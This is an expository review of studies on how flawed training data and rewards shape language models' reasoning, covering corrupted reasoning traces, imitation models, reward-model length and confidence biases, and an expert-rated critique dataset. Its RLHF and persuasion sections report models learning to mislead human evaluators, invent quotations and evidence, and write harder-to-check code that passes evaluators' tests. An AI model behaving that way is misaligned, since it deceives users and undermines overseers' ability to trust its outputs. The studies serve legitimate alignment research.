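More recent experiments damage the reasoning in the training data directly. Many current models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before answering. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about 4,600 traces that another model had written for maths problems. They then repeated the training with the traces altered in various ways and compared average accuracy on four maths benchmarks.

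| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

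Training on traces that ended in a wrong answer lowered accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points compared with training on correct traces, but that is a third of the 9.6 points gained from the correct traces. Some of that loss may be chance, since removing half of the sentences with words such as "wait" led to higher accuracy than removing a fifth of them. A trace that ends in a wrong answer may also contain mostly correct steps.

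Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters much more than its content. But their idea of structure includes whether each step follows from the ones before it, which is part of substance as defined earlier. The model still learned from traces with many wrong numbers, but it gained nothing from traces with their steps in a random order. The results therefore don't show that a model can learn good reasoning from arguments whose steps don't support each other.

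In other experiments, models did learn from completely irrelevant traces. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to find paths through mazes. Some models saw only the correct path for each maze, while others first saw a trace of a standard search algorithm. A third group saw traces swapped between mazes, so each trace described the search of a different maze from the one the model had to solve. On mazes like those in training, models trained without traces found a valid path 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.9% for correct traces and 83.3% for swapped ones. On another type of maze, models trained on swapped traces succeeded 89.1% of the time, compared with 56.2% for correct traces.

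These models had no pretraining, so existing knowledge can't explain why irrelevant traces helped them. Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results from fine-tuning a pretrained model. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating such traces as thinking, describes a related experiment on question answering. Models fine-tuned on incorrect traces with correct final answers did better than models fine-tuned on correct traces.

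Swapped traces don't always help. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems, again with traces swapped between problems. The models answered 82% of problems correctly at the difficulty levels they had trained on, slightly below the 88% for models trained without traces. On the hardest of those problems, which needed 15 operations, accuracy was 99% with correct traces, 20% with swapped traces and 25% with none. It is unclear why swapped traces helped so much in mazes but not on these word problems.

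Partial damage did much less harm. When Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the words and symbols in only the first 30% of each trace's sentences, accuracy on the 15-operation problems was 75%, three times as high as without traces.

These accuracy figures all measure final answers, and none of the models trained on swapped traces wrote a valid trace. That is also a problem for a developer who wants a model to write arguments. In maths the working is useful mainly because it leads to the answer, but in an argument the working is what people read. A model that reached sensible conclusions through irrelevant steps would write bad arguments, though it might still be a useful judge if the developer needs only its verdicts.

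### Random errors and shared tastes

The experiments on pretrained models are consistent with both views. A model that improves after training on wrong answers may have learned the form of careful work, such as trying an approach, checking it and starting again, or the examples may have led it to use abilities it already had.

Li and colleagues found some support for each explanation. Their fine-tuned models did about as well as the original models did when the originals had 2 to 16 attempts at each problem and got credit for any correct one. Models that rarely succeeded even with several attempts gained little from fine-tuning, which fits the view that fine-tuning brings out existing ability. But the model trained on shuffled steps learned the style of self-correction without correcting anything. It began more than 92% of its answers with words such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there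 was anything to reconsider.

Which of these happens with rated arguments depends partly on whether the raters' mistakes are random or come from a shared taste. Suppose raters choose the sounder of two arguments 80% of the time. If their mistakes are random, the sounder argument wins about 80% of the time in every type of pair. A model that learned this pattern would always pick the sounder argument as the more likely winner, even though a fifth of its training labels were wrong.

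Now suppose that the raters always choose the more polished argument, which is also the sounder one in 80% of pairs. The labels are as accurate as before, but a model that fits them perfectly will be wrong on every discordant pair, where the less polished argument is sounder.

Most raters probably fall in between. Suppose the sounder argument wins 80% of the time against an equally polished rival, but only 60% of the time against a more polished one. A judge model that only has to pick the winner can still learn to pick the sounder argument every time, because that argument usually wins in both cases. A reward model also has to learn how often each argument wins. In the Bradley–Terry model, an 80% chance of winning means a lead of 1.39 points, and a 60% chance means a lead of 0.41. The reward model would therefore learn that extra polish is worth 0.98 points. A writing model trained on its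 scores would gain about 70% as much from adding polish as from replacing the weaker argument with the sounder one.

If raters choose the polished argument in more than half of the discordant pairs, a judge model that fits their ratings will get those pairs wrong too. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* may have shown a similar bias, since their preference for the excellent answers disappeared when those answers were the shorter ones.

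These calculations assume that the model fits the ratings closely. Optimists can reply that fine-tuning is usually too short to produce a close fit, and that a pretrained model may learn to favour sound arguments before it learns the raters' tastes. The large student models that copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes support this reply, though the students that quickly learned length-based errors are evidence against it.

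There is little direct evidence on which is more likely when raters are biased. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that earlier work generally assumed clean data, but real supervisors and datasets often have systematic biases. It proposes training the student on the supervisor's labels, then retraining it on the examples it is most confident about. With rated arguments, this could remove random errors, but if the student is most confident when one argument is clearly more polished, retraining could strengthen its preference for polish.

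## Evidence from models trained to write

A direct test of these two views would use two sets of arguments that readers find equally persuasive, one well reasoned and the other badly reasoned. Researchers would fine-tune a copy of the same model on each set, then have experts score the reasoning in new arguments from both copies without knowing which copy wrote each one. If models pick up persuasive style at the expense of reasoning, the copy trained on badly reasoned arguments should reason worse than the other, and perhaps worse than the original model. If models mostly apply judgement they already have, the two copies should reason about equally well.

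None of the studies below ran this test, so none isolates persuasive but weakly reasoned text as a cause of bad reasoning. Each tests only part of the explanation.

### Imitating ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and concluded that the resulting models nearly matched ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims by training their own imitation models from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two versions of Meta's LLaMA (7 and 13 billion). Most of their training data came from ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online, including about 50,000 from the website ShareGPT. They varied the amount of data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens (words or parts of words).

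About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. They rated around 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. More imitation data soon stopped improving these ratings, but starting from a larger model improved them.

The researchers then tested the models on exam questions, short programming problems and factual questions. Training on the broad mix of ChatGPT conversations didn't raise accuracy on any of these benchmarks, and sometimes lowered it. The scores on Natural Questions, the factual benchmark, were:

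| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation data | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the benchmark | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. While the models trained on the broad mix got worse at factual questions, their style moved steadily closer to ChatGPT's. To see how close they could reasonably get, the researchers also compared ChatGPT's answers with a second set of ChatGPT answers to the same prompts.

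| Similarity to ChatGPT's answers | LLaMA | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | Second set of ChatGPT answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

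The imitation models learned the authoritative tone first. After 20 million tokens, their answers already sounded as confident as ChatGPT's, although the models were still learning when to use a list. In one example, a user asks how one family of reinforcement learning algorithms improves on an older one, and both ChatGPT and the imitation model give an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. Gudibande and colleagues judged ChatGPT's answer mostly correct and the imitation model's completely wrong. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', so a developer who used GPT-4 as a judge would probably have missed the problem too.

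The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn style without substance and that raters may not notice. But it doesn't show that flawed training text caused this, because the models were imitating a system that had much more knowledge. A few thousand examples can teach a small model the layout of an expert's answers but not the expert's knowledge. The same could happen with sound arguments, even if the raters had chosen them perfectly.

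Gudibande and colleagues draw a conclusion close to the superficial alignment hypothesis. They also warn that training a model on answers beyond its knowledge may teach it to guess.

Some of the lost accuracy may also be an artefact of the test. The researchers suspect that the conversational training data clashed with the benchmarks' format. On Natural Questions, an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches a short reference answer, so a chatty answer could be marked wrong even when it contained the right fact. None of the three benchmarks measured how well the models argue.

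The study is now mainly of historical interest because all its models are tiny or weak by current standards. Later results with stronger models are more encouraging. In the maths experiments by Li and colleagues described above, a model fine-tuned on another model's reasoning traces got more final answers right, an improvement that style alone can't explain.

The two results seem to differ because Li and colleagues started from a much more capable model and trained it on a single subject. In the 2023 study, too, larger models did better and narrow training data worked. Training on the 6,000 targeted questions closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT on Natural Questions for the smaller LLaMA model and almost two thirds for the larger one. Imitation therefore seems to work when the model can nearly do the task already and the examples stick to that task. Neither study tested whether current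 models can nearly judge a philosophical argument already.

### Learning to convince evaluators

Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning can teach a model persuasive habits that its training text doesn't contain. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. RLHF usually uses a reward model, as described earlier.

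Their first task was QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. For each question, a 7-billion-parameter model had to choose between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of arguments about such questions and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots.

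The second task was to write programs. The researchers didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. They chose this rule because their evaluators mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests.

People then judged answers from before and after the reinforcement learning without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

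| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, evaluators approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of the answers, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase.

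Before training, the model often undermined its own arguments for wrong answers. In one case it began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B, and the evaluator noticed. After training, it stuck to one answer, invented more convincing quotations and made subtler causal mistakes. Consistency is normally part of good reasoning, so some of what the model learned went beyond surface features, although its arguments did not become more accurate.

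The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3%, but evaluators easily found its mistake because the layout was clear.

Wen and colleagues also trained versions with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers. These versions gave more correct answers, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused much of the problem. In the reading task, though, the perfect reward did not depend on the argument, so training did not push the model to make its arguments convincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. The comparison therefore changed both how accurate the reward was and whether it encouraged persuasive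 writing.

### The dispute over the reading results

Other researchers later inspected the code and found that the reading task had been nearly impossible during training. The writing model received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. GPT-4o classified the shortened text as insufficient to answer the question in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all. A table of training inputs in Wen and colleagues' paper is consistent with this, since it lists the question, answer options and argument, but no passage.

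In most cases, then, the writing model couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The writing model could still raise its reward by making its arguments sound better. When the critics repeated the training, their models ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

The critics re-ran one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward model. With the original setup, they again found that the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, had it reason before answering, and gave both the writing model and the reward model the full passage. With these changes, both the reward and accuracy rose, and accuracy passed 70%.

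The critics also tried the newer model and prompts with the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell during training. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore came from using the full passage. The newer model or the new prompts stopped the decline, but the critics didn't test which of the two mattered.

They also didn't repeat the human evaluation, so they can't rule out that a model whose accuracy stays near chance still learns to write more convincing arguments for its wrong answers. The re-run with full passages makes this less of a worry for a model that can see the evidence, which could earn more reward by finding the right answer.

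The original team replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, to imitate judges who have no time to check a long text. They pointed out that popular training software commonly cuts texts short, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They had never trained or prompted the model to deceive, nor explicitly rewarded deception, so they still describe the behaviour as unintended, though they accept that people may disagree about where to draw that line. The critics object that the paper never mentioned these restrictions. They add that judges in the earlier work the team followed had extra help, including a tool that marked which quotations came from the passage.

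Evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, which the critics don't dispute. The programming result also stands for now. The training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. But the reading results no longer support the claim that standard RLHF has this effect, because the model was trained on questions it couldn't answer, which few developers would knowingly do.

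The flawed setup may still resemble how some arguments are rated. A crowd worker who reads a short argument about school funding usually can't check its premises, much as the reward model couldn't check the passage. If the writing model also lacks the facts, training on those ratings could produce a similar result. However, the experiment varied the reward and did not compare well-reasoned training examples with badly reasoned ones.

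### Fine-tuning on forum arguments

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. In *Auditing Counterfire*, Verma, Jaidka and Churina (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Koala-13B on 70,000 pairs, each made up of a political post from the forum and a winning counter-argument. Koala-13B is a version of LLaMA that already had some training as a chatbot. This fine-tuning is close to the imitation method described earlier.

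The study measured logic only through crowd workers' impressions. For each version of each model, eight workers, paid $0.10 per task, rated 100 counter-arguments for grammar, relevance, content, logic and overall effectiveness, on five levels from "poor" to "flawless". Verma and colleagues report that the fine-tuned Koala scored below the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on all five qualities. This compares two different models, so it doesn't show what fine-tuning did to either one.

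Their automatic scores do allow a comparison before and after fine-tuning. Each model wrote under three separate style instructions: to be convincing, to justify its points with facts and references, and to ask the reader questions. The quality score runs from 0 to 1 and comes from Project Debater, an IBM debating system. Higher reading-ease scores mean simpler text.

| Model and instruction | Quality score, before → after | Reading ease, before → after |
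|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, convincing | 0.74 → 0.76 | 40.9 → 54.2 |
| GPT-3.5, justification | 0.81 → 0.46 | 41.8 → 55.2 |
| GPT-3.5, questions | 0.75 → 0.63 | 46.2 → 54.0 |
| Koala, convincing | 0.89 → 0.60 | 56.2 → 74.1 |
| Koala, justification | 0.87 → 0.61 | 56.2 → 73.8 |
| Koala, questions | 0.76 → 0.66 | 53.2 → 74.2 |

Fine-tuning made the text simpler in every case and lowered the quality score in five of six. The lower scores do not establish that the models' reasoning got worse, because the scoring software may score tidy essays higher than forum posts, and Verma and colleagues warn that its scores may not match readers' preferences. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 also sometimes left its counter-arguments unfinished, which could lower its score whatever the quality of its reasoning.

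It isn't clear whether training on winning arguments made the models more persuasive. In a separate survey, 1,879 people tended to rank human-written counter-arguments as more persuasive than those by GPT-3.5, but the survey used GPT-3.5 without this fine-tuning.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Noisy Data for Political Argument Generation and Post Guidance*, Churina and Jaidka (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on several subsets of political posts from Reddit and Twitter, which they hadn't selected for persuasiveness. They scored the model's output with the Perspective API, a Google tool that rates the tone of a text. After training on Reddit posts, the model scored 0.21 for toxicity, close to the 0.18 of the original posts. Without fine-tuning, but with a few example posts in its prompt, it scored 0.06. The model without fine-tuning also scored higher for curiosity than real Reddit users (0.94,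 compared with 0.70), and fine-tuning lowered its score to 0.76.

The fine-tuned model therefore picked up the tone of its training text, including some of the hostility, much better than the prompted one. Churina and Jaidka didn't score logic. Their closest measure is a "justification" label for posts that support a claim with facts or personal experience. A post can get that label even if the facts are irrelevant to its conclusion.

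### Training for persuasion

The best available evidence comes from a study that selected training text by its measured effect on people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models that tried to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation. A language model with web search then checked the factual claims the models had made, and the accuracy scores it gave correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

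In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from an earlier round. The models' persuasive effect barely changed (up 0.26 percentage points, which could easily be chance), and the share of their claims that were accurate rose by 4.89 points. If training on persuasive text had taught the models to persuade at the expense of substance, they should have become more persuasive and less accurate.

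This is encouraging for the optimists, but the gain in accuracy may have nothing to do with selecting for persuasiveness. The baseline was the same Llama models fine-tuned on ordinary chat, and the researchers didn't fine-tune a version on unpersuasive or randomly chosen conversations from the same pool. Many of the conversations in the pool were with GPT-4o, so the Llama models may have become more accurate by imitating a better-informed writer.

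The other method in the same experiment had the opposite effect. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one. This made the conversations 2.32 points more persuasive, but the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points. The reward model selected replies but didn't train the Llama model, so the result shows what selecting for persuasion favours, not what a model would learn from it.

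It mostly favoured replies with more factual claims. Across the study, conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive, and instructions to use facts and evidence worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to the user's values. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have helped. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This gave them some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of making many claims.

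The number of claims in an argument can reflect either style or substance. Relevant evidence strengthens an argument and may reasonably persuade readers. But a model can also add claims without checking them or connecting them to its conclusion. The study measured only whether each claim was true, so an argument of true but irrelevant facts would have received a perfect score.

*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) tested whether fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on harmless persuasive text made it try to persuade users without being asked. On conspiracy theories, the rate of such attempts rose from 23% to 59%. The model had learned a habit of arguing and applied it to claims with little support. The test counted only attempts at persuasion and did not measure whether the arguments themselves got worse.

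The strongest negative results come from an experiment that rewarded persuasion directly. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) built a game from criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. A small model played the prosecutor and another model played a juror. The prosecutor was supposed to use only the evidence supplied for the case, which made invented evidence easy to identify. Its reward depended on how much it raised the juror's stated probability of convicting, with a small bonus for correct formatting.

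After 100 training steps, models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters playing a prosecutor both raised a sceptical juror's probability of convicting by 0.86 on average, compared with 0.49 and 0.37 before training. The number of pieces of evidence they invented per game also rose from about one to more than six. The fabrication carried over to games they hadn't trained on, where they had to sell a house or give nutrition advice.

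The models could have learned to argue more logically instead. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games and found that logical appeals, misrepresentation and false information were all associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. The reward didn't distinguish between these strategies. As in the experiments on shortcut learning, training may have favoured whichever successful strategy was easiest to find.

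These results may not carry over to people. The juror was a language model, and the same model audited the arguments for invented evidence, so its blind spots could have affected both the reward and the measurements. The experiment also didn't use rated text. It shows what can happen when a developer rewards almost nothing but persuasion, whereas human raters usually give some weight to substance.

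Training for persuasion apparently weakened the prosecutor models' judgement as well as changing how they argued. Wei and colleagues showed the models their own invented claims alongside the real evidence and asked whether each claim was true. Later versions were worse at recognising the same inventions, although the inventions they produced themselves were more obvious. Training a model to detect inventions didn't reliably make it argue more honestly. The best results came from telling the model which strategies were acceptable and penalising it for using others, and a small amount of fine-tuning on honest examples helped further.

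## Evidence from models trained to judge

The studies in the previous section had to assess models by the text those models wrote. Reward models and judge models are easier to test because they score text, so researchers can change one feature of a text and see whether the score changes.

### Length in early reward models

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from longer answers. They trained a reward model on each of three collections of preference pairs, then used each reward model to train the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, compared by people. Stack contains technical answers from Stack Exchange, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, with instructions that made one of them worse.

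In all three cases, training made the answers longer. The researchers grouped answers of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. The rest of the increase in reward came from the shift towards longer answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens, before → after | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that length doesn't explain | 2% | 53% | 27% |
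| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and the reward model's score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

On WebGPT, length explained all but 2% of the gain. That estimate is shaky because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. But length still explained all but 15% of the gain in a version with a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, which kept the answers shorter. The gain on Stack may have depended less on length partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length.

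The preference pairs favoured long answers only slightly. On WebGPT, always choosing the longer answer would match the raters 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores rose steeply with length. Research on shortcut learning would predict this, since length is easy to detect. Singhal and colleagues also tracked the reward models during training and found that their confidence stayed low on most pairs. Their confident predictions usually favoured the longer answer, and most of their confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred.

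The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Language models standing in for human judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, about the same as for answers from normal training (58% and 63%). These judges may themselves favour long answers, but training for length must also have changed the answers in other ways, perhaps by making them more descriptive. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model produced even longer answers, which won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD.

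One attempted remedy was to balance the training pairs so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. It worked well on Stack, where the correlation with length disappeared and the trained model wrote shorter answers that the judges preferred. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation but reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to chance and suggests that the reward model had learned little besides length.

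### A correction for length

Direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, has the same problem. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Ermon and colleagues trained a small model on conversations in which the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. The trained model wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the usual range in the data.

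To correct this, Park and colleagues add a term for length to the score that each answer gets in the Bradley–Terry formula:

r(y) = β × log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ) + α × length(y)

Adding points for length during training can correct a bias towards length because the scores only have to account for the raters' choices. If the length term explains part of the preference for a longer answer, training doesn't have to raise the model's probability of that answer as much.

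Suppose α is 0.01, the value they used for some of the conversation models, and the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one. At the start of training, p equals p₀, so the first term is zero for both answers and the longer one scores 1 point higher. The formula gives it a 0.73 probability of being preferred instead of 0.5. A pair's influence on training is proportional to 1 minus this probability, so it falls from 0.5 to 0.27. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the pair's influence rises to 0.73. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the raters chose the shorter answer.

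With the correction, answers stayed much closer to their original length, and GPT-4 rated them about as highly as those from standard training. Standard training can also produce shorter answers if the model stays closer to its starting point, but the corrected answers won nearly 20% more often than these on conversations and nearly 15% more often on summaries. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes another variant, which shortened answers by 10–40% and improved performance, especially on reasoning.

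An argument that is longer because it answers an obvious objection gets the same correction from the length term as one that repeats itself. The correction could therefore remove some of the raters' justified preference for longer arguments along with their bias.

### Length and confidence in newer reward models

Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length from their training data, and some seem to have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one, based on the DeBERTa model, on school maths problems. For each problem, they collected a wrong solution and a correct solution of similar length, then had a language model expand the correct one to more than twice its length. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

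| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The older model couldn't tell correct solutions from wrong ones when they had similar lengths, but it usually chose the correct solution when that solution was lengthened. All four newer models did worse when the correct solution was lengthened. Some of the lengthened solutions may have deserved a lower score for padding, but not a lower score than a wrong solution.

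The direction of the bias may also depend on the text. On a broader benchmark, the Llama-based Skywork model still tended to score longer answers higher (a rank correlation of 0.27), although the longer answers may have been better.

The bias against uncertainty was more consistent. Fein and colleagues took short answers to factual and reasoning questions and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some of them. A wrong answer should score higher when it is hedged, but the Skywork Llama model, which led a major reward model benchmark at the time, scored the hedged version higher only 2.4% of the time on one set of exam questions. When it compared a hedged correct answer with a plainly stated wrong one, it chose the correct answer only 46.3% of the time. Across all five models and four sets of questions, hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

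The crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study had a similar bias towards assertive answers. The reward models may have learned this bias from ratings like the workers', but the tests don't show where it came from.

Reward models may also respond to layout. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as possible sources of bias, and measures each by how often it appears. Fein and colleagues found that scores also depend weakly on whether a text resembles a particular language model's writing. The correlations averaged about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairs of reward model and writing model.

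### When a correction moves the problem

Reducing a reward model's reliance on one surface feature can make a writing model exploit another. Much the same team, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning with the Skywork Llama reward model, subtracting a simple penalty for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

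With λ at 8, every additional 100 tokens subtracted 8 points. The penalty reduced average length from 204 to 170 tokens without lowering accuracy on multiple-choice questions. But when the model answered factual questions in its own words, its accuracy fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty had left accuracy and confidence on these questions at about their original levels, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the change.

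Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedges add words and the reward model already scores them lower. Shorter answers may also have left out working that helped the model reach the right answer. The experiment used one small writing model and one reward model, so the effect may be smaller with other models. However, the team also reviewed 30 published attempts to correct biases in preference training. None had measured enough other features to show that it had removed one bias without creating or strengthening another.

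A developer who adjusts argument ratings for length might therefore end up with a model that writes shorter but more confident arguments. These experiments can't confirm that, because they mostly measured accuracy on questions with known answers, and philosophical arguments can't be checked that way.

### A dataset of rated critiques

The dataset that contains the Aunt Dahlia critiques, known as LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), takes expert ratings as its standard instead. Each entry pairs a position text, which argues for or states a view, with a critique of it. The positions come from sources such as books, blogs, philosophy coursework and language models, and cover topics including ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Experts give each critique seven ratings from 0 to 1:

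- **Centrality:** how much it would damage the position if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength:** how far the critique refutes those claims.
- **Correctness:** how much of what the critique says is true.
- **Clarity:** how precisely a reader can work out what it means, after some effort.
- **Dead weight:** how much of it contributes nothing to the argument.
- **Single issue:** whether it concentrates on one problem.
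- **Overall:** how good it is, all things considered.

The overall rating starts from strength multiplied by centrality. For example, one position in the dataset argues for approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because it lets them vote honestly without thinking about strategy. A critique describes a voter who likes two candidates almost equally but still has a strategic reason to vote for only one. Emery Cooper, the main rater, gave the critique full marks for correctness and clarity, but only 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength. Multiplying centrality by strength gives about 0.34, and her overall rating was 0.35. A critique can therefore be clear and entirely correct but still get a low score because it only slightly weakens the position.

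The 2025 paper describes 951 rated critiques of 442 positions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. The experts agree with one another much more than models agree with them, but Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a judge model trained on this data learns mainly from one person's judgement.

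LMCA makes up 60% of the index, which combines three tests of how well models reason about questions that nobody can settle by experiment or proof. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a model's LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. The dataset's creators estimate that even an excellent judge would score only about 85, because the experts' ratings contain some noise. They share the data only on request, which makes it harder for others to check results that depend on it.

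How the team collected critiques also created patterns that a judge model could exploit. Language models wrote about half of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version. The team generated a large number of these, had its best judge models rate them, and picked many on which those judges disagreed. It also added some that the judges had rated highly, including some they had overrated, and made the final selection by hand. This makes the dataset more difficult, but it also makes the model-written critiques disproportionately weak, while the long critiques that team members wrote are almost always strong.

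Cooper and colleagues warn that a model could therefore probably do well on the dataset "in meaningless ways", such as by giving low scores to anything that sounds like a language model and high scores to anything long, without following the arguments. Except in some early ratings, the experts didn't see where a critique came from, but they could often guess.

### Fine-tuning a judge on expert ratings

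*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, an August 2026 post by researchers from the same project, describes how they fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen 3.6-27B on the dataset to act as a judge. Judge models usually write out their reasoning before giving a rating, but the researchers asked this one for only a single digit from 0 to 9. Its rating was the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each.

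Skipping the written reasoning made it possible to train on the ratings alone, which is useful because experts rarely write out their full reasoning. It also removed the random variation from generating several written answers. Qwen lost little accuracy as a result.

The researchers could have trained only the average to match the expert's rating. But then a model could fit a middling rating by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9. They instead gave each digit d a target probability q(d) that follows a bell curve around the expert's rating m, converted to the same scale:

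q(d) is proportional to exp( −(d − m)² / (2σ²) )

Here σ sets the width of the curve. If p(d) is the model's probability for a digit, training maximises

sum over the ten digits of q(d) × log p(d)

If the expert's rating corresponds to 3, the target puts most of the probability near 3 and very little on 9. Training therefore penalizes a near miss much less than a large one, which makes sense because the expert's exact score is uncertain.

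They measured the results by ranking error. For each pair of critiques of the same position, a judge gets an error of 0 if it puts them in the expert's order. If it reverses them, the error is the difference between the expert's two scores, so reversing critiques scored 0.9 and 0.1 gives an error of 0.8, while reversing critiques scored 0.45 and 0.43 gives 0.02. If the judge rates them equally, the error is half the difference. In the 2025 paper, which used an earlier version of the data, random ratings had an average error of 0.173 and the best model, GPT-5, had 0.080.

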